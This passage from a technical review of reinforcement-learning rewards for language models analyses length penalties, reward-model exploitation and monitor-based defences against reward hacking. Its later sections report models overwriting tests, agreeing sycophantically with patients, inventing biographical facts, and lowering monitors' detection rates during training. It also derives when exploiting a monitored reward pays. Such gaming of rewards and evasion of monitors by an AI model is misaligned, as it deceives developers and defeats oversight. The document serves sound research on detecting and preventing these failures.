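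With the upper clipping limit raised from 0.2 to 0.28, as in DAPO, entropy recovered after an initial drop instead of collapsing. Before the change, about 1% of tokens had been hitting the clipping limits, and many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning.

**Dynamic sampling**, also from DAPO, replaces prompts where all 16 rollouts earn the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half of the prompts earned no reward, mostly because every answer ran past the cutoff. Later, nearly 40% earned full reward on every rollout. Without dynamic sampling, average length settled near 2,000 tokens, well below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues explain that easy prompts dominated the batch and trained the model to write too little. But a prompt with equal rewards has zero advantages, so it can't have this effect directly. Replacing it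 mainly makes room for a prompt with nonzero advantages, often a harder one.

The table gives results for the full recipe. The average accuracies are simple means over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, before | 29.8% | 51.7% | 10,499 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DLER | 34.4% | 56.7% | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before | 55.4% | 68.0% | 7,747 |
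| DeepSeek-R1-7B, DLER | 55.6% | 69.7% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B, before | 66.4% | 73.4% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron-8B, DLER | 63.5% | 73.4% | 2,735 |

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that outputs became over 70% shorter. The reduction was 77% for the smallest model and 69% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and both improved on all five benchmarks. Nemotron, a stronger model trained with a 6,000-token cutoff, lost almost 3 points on AIME. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the public training data, which may be too easy for Nemotron. They recovered the lost points by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME, and its outputs were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

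The 7-billion-parameter model was also trained with three other length penalties under the same recipe. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, and none was better on both. The plain cutoff required the least computation, because the program can stop generating at 4,000 tokens.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes the problem to the reward and Liu and colleagues attribute it to the optimiser, so they disagree on what to fix. However, each main conclusion came from experiments that varied only the suspected factor. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested 11 reward configurations, all with standard GRPO. Liu and colleagues mostly kept the cutoff and changed the optimiser, and their four penalties did not include the $-\beta\ell$ penalty on wrong answers.

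The accounts are compatible if outputs collapse only when the reward always favours shorter answers and the optimiser cancels that reward's weight. DLER's cutoff gives wrong answers the same reward at every length and stops rewarding brevity below 4,000 tokens, so its success doesn't show that a continuous penalty on wrong answers would be safe. Peng and colleagues' method is also consistent with this explanation, because it preserves the effect of β and doesn't reward or penalise wrong answers for their length.

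Training with each combination of two rewards and two optimisers would separate the explanations. One reward gives a brevity bonus only for correct answers, and the other adds $-\beta\ell$ for wrong answers, with the sign checked. One optimiser is standard GRPO, and the other uses batch normalisation and discards groups in which every answer is wrong.

| If the cause is | The runs that should collapse more often |
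|---|---|
| the penalty on wrong answers | Both optimisers, with the penalty |
| GRPO's optimisation | Both rewards, under GRPO |
| the penalty at full strength in all-wrong groups | GRPO with the penalty |

The program has to use correctness to decide which groups to discard. DLER's filter uses total reward, which works with a length cutoff. With a continuous length penalty, however, wrong answers of different lengths get different rewards, so a group of only wrong answers would pass the filter.

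If half of the GRPO runs without the penalty collapse, three seeds per setting are too few. Ten collapses in ten runs with the penalty, against five in ten without it, would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. Running ten seeds in each of the four settings takes 40 runs, or about 1,900 GPU-hours at the 48 hours per run that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports. A first test that needs less compute is to run GRPO with β = 0.01 and set the advantages in all-wrong groups to zero. If those runs collapse as often as before, all-wrong groups are not the main cause.

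### Answers with nothing but digits

Outputs can become too short even without a length penalty. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a correctness reward and two format rewards. One format reward was for giving an integer, since GSM8K answers are whole numbers, and the other was for putting the answer in XML tags.

In the reported run, outputs shrank sharply and the integer reward jumped at the same time. The model had learned to write a few tokens of only digits, while its correctness reward stayed low and its XML reward did not change. Some reported responses were as short as 10 tokens.

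They describe the integer reward in one place as rewarding responses that contain an integer and in another as checking that the output is an integer. Only the second description explains why the model dropped its reasoning, because an ordinary worked solution satisfies the first. The missing tags suggest that the program may look for an integer inside the answer tags but read the whole response when there are none. A bare number would then pass, and an untagged solution with words would fail.

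A weak model can earn more reward by giving a bare number instead of a worked solution. Suppose the integer reward is worth 0.5, and the model earns it in 20% of its worked solutions and 95% of its bare numbers. Switching to bare numbers would then add an average of 0.375 points from the integer reward. The model solved 27.8% of the test problems before training, so its total reward would rise even if its bare numbers were never correct.

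The shortening did more harm in some runs than in others. Final accuracy averaged 27.5% over three seeds, almost the same as before training, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Le and colleagues left out the integer reward on the harder AI-MO problems, and the same method did not collapse, but they also changed the dataset, the length limit and another format reward.

A developer can close this loophole by giving the integer reward only for a number inside valid answer tags. The model could still put a guess in the tags and skip the reasoning, so the format rewards must also total less than the accuracy reward that reasoning adds.

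## When the second reward is a learned score or a monitor's verdict

A developer could have found the flaw in the integer reward by reading the program that checked for integers. Developers can't find a reward model's flaws this way, because the model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Before training the policy, they can only measure how often the reward model agrees with people on a sample of ordinary outputs. Training then moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, including those the reward model overrates, so the agreement measured beforehand may no longer hold.

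### How training finds rare mistakes

Suppose a reward model gives good answers a score of 3 and one kind of nonsense a score of 10. The untrained policy writes one such answer for every 10,000 good ones. A test on 1,000 pairs of answers has only an 18% chance of including any nonsense, and a single case would lower the measured agreement by 0.1 percentage points.

For the KL-penalised objective, the best policy has a known form:

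$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The ratio of nonsense to good answers grows by a factor of $e^{7/\beta}$. At β = 1, the best policy produces one nonsense answer for every nine good ones. At β = 0.5, it produces 120 for every good one. Both cases use the same reward model, but the lower β optimises against it more strongly. Training may stop before it reaches the best policy, but it moves in that direction.

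Rules have errors too. In the translation experiments, the readability formula gave a high score to English text. But a developer who knows the formula can work out how a model could exploit it. The calibration term in RLCR has no learned part, since it compares the stated confidence with a checked answer.

### Bounding the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit how much a high score can earn. In one of their PPO setups, several methods began to exploit the reward model when its average score reached about 6. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the answer's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference answers, which the initial model writes for the same prompt:

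$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The logistic function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer over that reference.

In the example above, if the reference scores 0, a good answer gets a reward of 0.953 and the nonsense gets 0.99995. Because the rewards are closer together, β has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.075 to favour good answers over the reference as strongly as before. Even then, the nonsense becomes only 1.9 times as common relative to good answers, or about one nonsense answer for every 5,300 good ones.

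A bounded score is also easier to combine with another reward. A PAR score with a weight of 0.25 can add at most 0.25 to a correctness reward of 1. At the same weight, a raw score of 10 would add 2.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that matched held-out preferences about 70% of the time. The table shows each trained model's length-corrected win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

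| Reward in PPO | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 |
| Standardised score | 0.0% | 69.9% | 3,183 |
| Clipped score | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 |
| Five reward models merged | 60.7% | 70.0% | 1,073 |
| Score scaled between minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 |
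| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 |

After one pass through the data, training on the raw score had ruined the model. When asked for presentation slides, it once produced a string of unrelated technical and poetic phrases. But the best checkpoint from the same run was as good as PAR's best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR prevents the later decline without raising the best result. A developer with a reliable outside judge could therefore train on the raw score and stop before the model declines.

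In the table of final results, PAR leads min-max scaling by 3.8 percentage points with the length correction and by 4.4 without it, less than the lead of at least 5 points over competing methods reported in the abstract. PAR's final checkpoint also scored higher than its supposedly best one, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Limiting the reward is not enough if the limit rises with the scores. The clipped version kept scores within one standard deviation of their running average, which rises as scores rise, so the ceiling may have risen too. Min-max scaling held up for only one pass through the data, while PAR held up for two.

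The reference score matters because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. There, a small improvement in the score raises the reward by a quarter of its size. At an uncentred score of 4, the same improvement raises the reward by less than a fiftieth of its size. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, but the sigmoid did much worse without any reference.

PAR did not always prevent exploitation. With Llama3-8B on another dataset, HH-RLHF, the win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then declined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid had come too close to its upper limit.

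Their proofs add little to these results. One bounds the variance of the total reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite for the γ = 1 they used. The other is meant to show that this sigmoid minimises the variance of the gradient, but any flatter sigmoid does better by the measure the proof uses.

### What normalisation does to a bounded score

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the compression. Suppose five answers to a prompt score from 5 to 9 points above the reference.

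| Points above reference | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |
| GRPO advantage, raw score | −1.26 | −0.63 | 0 | +0.63 | +1.26 |
| GRPO advantage, PAR | −1.68 | −0.13 | +0.44 | +0.65 | +0.73 |

The PAR rewards differ by less than 0.007, but the update still favours the answer with the highest score. PAR only makes the advantages of the top three answers more similar. This may be why PAR was only slightly better than the raw score in Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiment, which used groups of five. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the differences in advantage small.

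They report no reward hacking under GRPO, because the score and the win rate eventually fell together, and they credit normalisation with preventing it. But normalisation does not always prevent reward hacking, since the readability exploit appeared under GRPO.

Their program's second reward is a penalty of 0.01 points for each token beyond 300, subtracted before the sigmoid is applied. For an answer 1 point above the reference, 200 extra tokens cut the reward from 0.73 to 0.27. For an answer 9 points above, the same 200 tokens cut it from 0.9999 to 0.9991. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on the highest-scoring answers, which are the most likely to be overrated. Subtracting a length penalty after the sigmoid would avoid this.

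Gradient regularisation and bounding the reward are meant to limit what a model gains from a reward model's mistakes. A monitor is instead meant to identify the outputs that exploit a reward, so that the developer can penalise or remove them.

### Three rewards with known flaws

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three tasks with flawed rewards and trained Qwen3-4B on them with GRPO. They used 16 rollouts per prompt, a small KL penalty and ten seeds per setting. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

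In the programming task, a solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model could replace the tests with its own. In the medical task, an answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician, and a wrong answer earned 0.5 if it agreed with a diagnosis the patient suggested. Half of the patients' suggestions were correct.

The medical reward resembles a rating from users who like answers that agree with them. Wong and colleagues cite the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company discussed in April 2025, as an example of reward hacking in a deployed model.

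Always agreeing with the patient earns 1 point on half of the questions and 0.5 on the others, an average of 0.75. They describe this as a suboptimal strategy because a correct answer earns more, but that is true only for a model that is usually correct. The untrained model answered only about a quarter of the training questions correctly, so agreeing earned far more than its own attempts did. The judge that scored the answers matched human judgements in 96% of 50 cases, so it was not the problem.

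The third task was to write a one-paragraph biography. The reward was the sum of three scores, each from 0 to 1, minus a small penalty for overly simple sentences. Detail was the number of factual claims divided by 15, correctness was the share of claims that a language model could confirm from Wikipedia, and quality was a judge's rating. The flawed version of the reward doubled the weight on detail.

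| Biographies | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted twice | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With double weight on detail, the model filled its biographies with invented dates, names and awards. Equal weights prevented this in training, even though they still give invented biographies a higher reward (1.46) than honest ones (at most 1.40). The model evidently did not find the higher-reward strategy within the 200 training steps.

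A high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. Multiplying detail by correctness instead rewards the number of confirmed claims, which, by the averages in the table, is about 2.7 per biography with equal weights and 1.6 when detail counts twice. The product would therefore favour the honest biographies, although the developer might also want to penalise each false claim.

### How large a penalty has to be

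Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor, a judge (a language model that reads the output) and a probe (a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations). In the programming task, the standard penalty for a flagged output was 3 points, the same as the reward for correctness. They also tried penalties of 1.5 and 6 points with probes.

Whether such a penalty can work depends on how often the model solves the problem. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $h$ the share of exploits that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest outputs that it flags by mistake. Let the penalty be $m$ times the correctness reward. An exploit earns $0.5+3-3mh$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3p-3mf$. Honesty pays better if

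$$m\,(h-f) > 1-p$$

The model solved about 35% of the problems when exploits typically began to spread. With a penalty of 3 points, $m = 1$, so $h-f$ has to exceed 65 percentage points. The table gives $h-f$ for several monitors, measured on held-out outputs before the monitors were used in training.

| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Other outputs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 1% | 12 |
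| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 41 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% | 64 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4% | 63 |
| Judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11% | 73 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% | 82 |

Neither the standard probe nor the Qwen judge was accurate enough, so exploiting the tests brought more reward even if the monitors stayed as accurate as they were at the start. Most runs with these monitors and the 3-point penalty did end in hacking, which Wong and colleagues define as exploits outnumbering correct answers or the model's accuracy falling below half its starting level.

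A penalty of 1.5 points would need a difference of 130 percentage points, which is impossible. Even with a perfect monitor, exploits would still earn 2 points, while honest attempts would average 1.55. This fits the finding that small penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. With a penalty of 6 points, a difference of 32.5 percentage points is enough, and larger penalties did suppress hacking more often.

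The inequality also explains why easier problems reduce hacking. The model initially solved 20% of Wong and colleagues' standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier ones. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the easier problems would occur about 4% of the time. An exploit still earned more than an honest attempt on the easier problems, but its average lead fell from 2.4 points to about 1.5, so the updates favoured it less strongly. Training for twice as long did not increase hacking.

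### The cost of a large penalty

A large penalty can make the monitor's verdict outweigh the task reward. In one version, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, so even slightly suspicious outputs lost some reward. When this penalty was set at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated and produced outputs that were almost never correct.

Suppose an honest program compiles but fails the tests, and the monitor gives it a score of 0.3. The program earns 0.5 and the monitor penalty subtracts 1.8, for a total of −1.3. An empty answer with a monitor score of 0 earns 0. So when the model cannot solve a problem, the empty answer gets the higher advantage, just as doing nothing was safest in the theorem-proving experiments that only penalised errors.

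This kind of failure was rare, with 12 cases in 670 runs. Two of the 12 used a reward for the share of tests passed, and their outputs grew until every one reached the length limit. One of these two runs had no loophole in its reward, so a developer can't assume that every degenerate run is a response to a monitor.

### Penalising flagged outputs or excluding them

Training can leave a flagged output out of the update instead of penalising it. Some developers apply the same masking to truncated rollouts. The table shows each reward minus the group mean for a group of four programs, all of which compile.

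| Program | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Exploit, flagged | +1.5 | −0.75 | −3.0 | none |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.0 |

Exclusion stops the update from reinforcing the exploit, but it does not directly lower the exploit's probability. A penalty of 3 gives the exploit the same reward as a wrong answer, so the update discourages it no more than a wrong answer. If the group contained no correct program, all the rewards would be equal and all the advantages would be zero, so only the larger penalty would discourage the exploit.

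Exclusion failed in four of ten runs even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to leave out every exploit. It failed because their definition counted a program as correct if it solved the problem, even if it also replaced the tests. Such programs stayed in the update and earned full reward, which reinforced both behaviors. Some failed attempts at replacing the tests stayed in too. Replacing the tests then spread to programs that did not solve the problem.

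A developer who excludes outputs should therefore flag the action (here, replacing the tests), whether or not the answer is correct. At this failure rate, an experiment with three seeds would have had a 22% chance of missing the problem.

Excluding many outputs also leaves fewer to learn from, and some groups may have too few left for a useful comparison. Wong and colleagues still recommend exclusion over a penalty for probes, because exclusion avoided most of the loss of reliability that penalties caused. Exclusion brought no benefit for judges.

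### When the monitor stops detecting the behaviour

Training against a monitor can reduce detection without reducing the behaviour. Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating monitors, randomly flipping some of the true labels. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the standard probe and the Qwen judge, even though its $h-f$ of 40 points was about the same as the probe's and far below the judge's. Unlike a real monitor's errors, random errors have no pattern that training could exploit.

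The judges' accuracy before training was a poor guide to which would work best. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical results on the held-out outputs, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM as the judge and 12.7% after training with Qwen. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen but not GLM.

A second judge is not an independent check either. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but all three declines are clear.

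Detection can deteriorate even if the model never exploits the reward. In one run with a lenient probe as the monitor, the probe initially flagged about 60% of the outputs, all mistakenly. By the end it flagged almost none, and no exploits had appeared. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known exploits, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who saw only the flags would probably have called this run a success, so a falling number of flags is not evidence of better behaviour. The developer also needs a measurement that does not depend on any monitor, such as hidden tests, and should regularly retest the monitor on labelled examples.

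Wong and colleagues applied their findings together in the other two tasks, using lower thresholds, easier problems, stronger judges and, for probes, exclusion instead of penalties. The table shows how the share of exploiting outputs changed compared with training without a monitor.

| Task and monitor | Standard penalty | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
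| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, the improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flawed term. The probe did so even though it flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a held-out test, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

The best biography judge eliminated the invented detail, but correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 with equal weights and no monitor. When a developer knows what is wrong with a reward, correcting the reward may work better than monitoring the result. All these experiments used one small model and flaws the researchers chose in advance, so they cannot show how well a monitor would handle an unknown flaw in a larger model.

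### Rewarding a clean verdict

A monitor can also read the model's reasoning and give a reward when it finds nothing suspicious. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this with GRPO in three tasks, using 7-billion-parameter models and three seeds:

- In the programming task, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a third, hidden test showed whether the program was a general solution.
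- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the formalisation task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the reward required only that the result compile.

Anwar and colleagues made exploits more likely at the start by training the model a little on examples for the programming task and adding hints to the prompt for mathematics.

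The monitor reward slowed the rise of hacking but did not prevent it. In the programming task, hacking declined for about 400 steps and then returned, while the monitor's accuracy fell. In all three tasks, the monitor's accuracy ended lower than it did without the monitor reward. But accuracy also fell sharply in mathematics and formalisation when the model trained on the task reward alone (λ = 0), so a developer who sees accuracy fall needs that control run before attributing the decline to the monitor reward.

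This reward goes to any output with a clean verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also tested a reward of +1 when the monitor's verdict was right and −1 when it was wrong. An exploit that the monitor detects then gets the same +1 as an honest solution judged clean, so misleading the monitor doesn't increase this reward. But this method requires the true label for every output, and a developer who had those labels could correct the main reward instead.

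### A reward for reasoning that predicts the answer

Their alternative needs no labels. It rewards mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the final output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output is an exploit. If $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, then

$$I(Z;O\mid X)=I(Z;Y\mid X)+I(Z;O\mid X,Y)$$

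The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output, and the first term on the right measures how much it reveals about the property. If that term is zero, a monitor that reads the reasoning can't be more accurate than an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. More generally, the improvement in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Z;Y\mid X)}$.

Raising the left side does not necessarily raise the useful term. For example, if the reasoning determines only which of two variable names a program uses, it contains information about the output but none about whether the program is an exploit. Anwar and colleagues prove that the reward helps if training only adds information to the reasoning, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this condition in practice.

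GRPO already produces the rollouts needed for an estimate. For rollout $i$, the program calculates how likely its output is after its own reasoning, and compares that with the average over the reasoning of all $K=16$ rollouts in the group:

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 samples of reasoning, the average is about 0.14 and the estimate is 1.7. If the probability is 0.8 after all 16, the estimate is 0, because the particular reasoning made no difference. The program divides the estimate by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result.

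With this term added to the task and monitor rewards, hacking disappeared in programming, never emerged in mathematics and fell substantially in formalisation. In programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did with the reward based on true labels. The constants differed between tasks (the cap was 0.5 for programming, 0.1 for mathematics and 1 for formalisation), so a developer would have to tune them for a new task.

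Another language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In mathematics, the judge rated the reasoning as almost equally complete under the two rewards that included the monitor, although the monitor's accuracy dropped with one and held up with the other. A monitor therefore can't necessarily rely on reasoning that looks complete to a judge.

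The estimate itself may be a better warning sign. Under the monitor reward, it fell along with the monitor's accuracy in programming (rank correlation 0.93) and mathematics (0.87). In formalisation the correlation was −0.1, so a developer would have to check that the estimate tracks accuracy before relying on it.

The reward is also easy to exploit because it favours unusual answers. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts reach the correct answer and one reaches a wrong answer, and each answer follows only from its own kind of reasoning. The estimate is $\log(16/15)=0.06$ for the correct rollouts and $\log 16=2.77$ for the wrong one. Capping the term at 0.1 keeps it from outweighing a correctness reward of 1. But in a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO can scale even a capped term up to full strength, as it does with a tiny length penalty.

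To test whether a stronger model would exploit the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions for 500 steps. When the prompt said that an evaluator rewarded predictable answers, 55% of the reasoning traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. The estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, an increase that Anwar and colleagues do not consider meaningful. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in about 1% of outputs.

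In the same experiment, the model's accuracy under the standard prompt was 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. With the mutual-information reward and the two prompts that described the evaluator, the model scored 91.3% and 90.0%, so the 81.6% may come from an unlucky run. Repeating both standard-prompt runs with several seeds would show whether the reward lowers accuracy.
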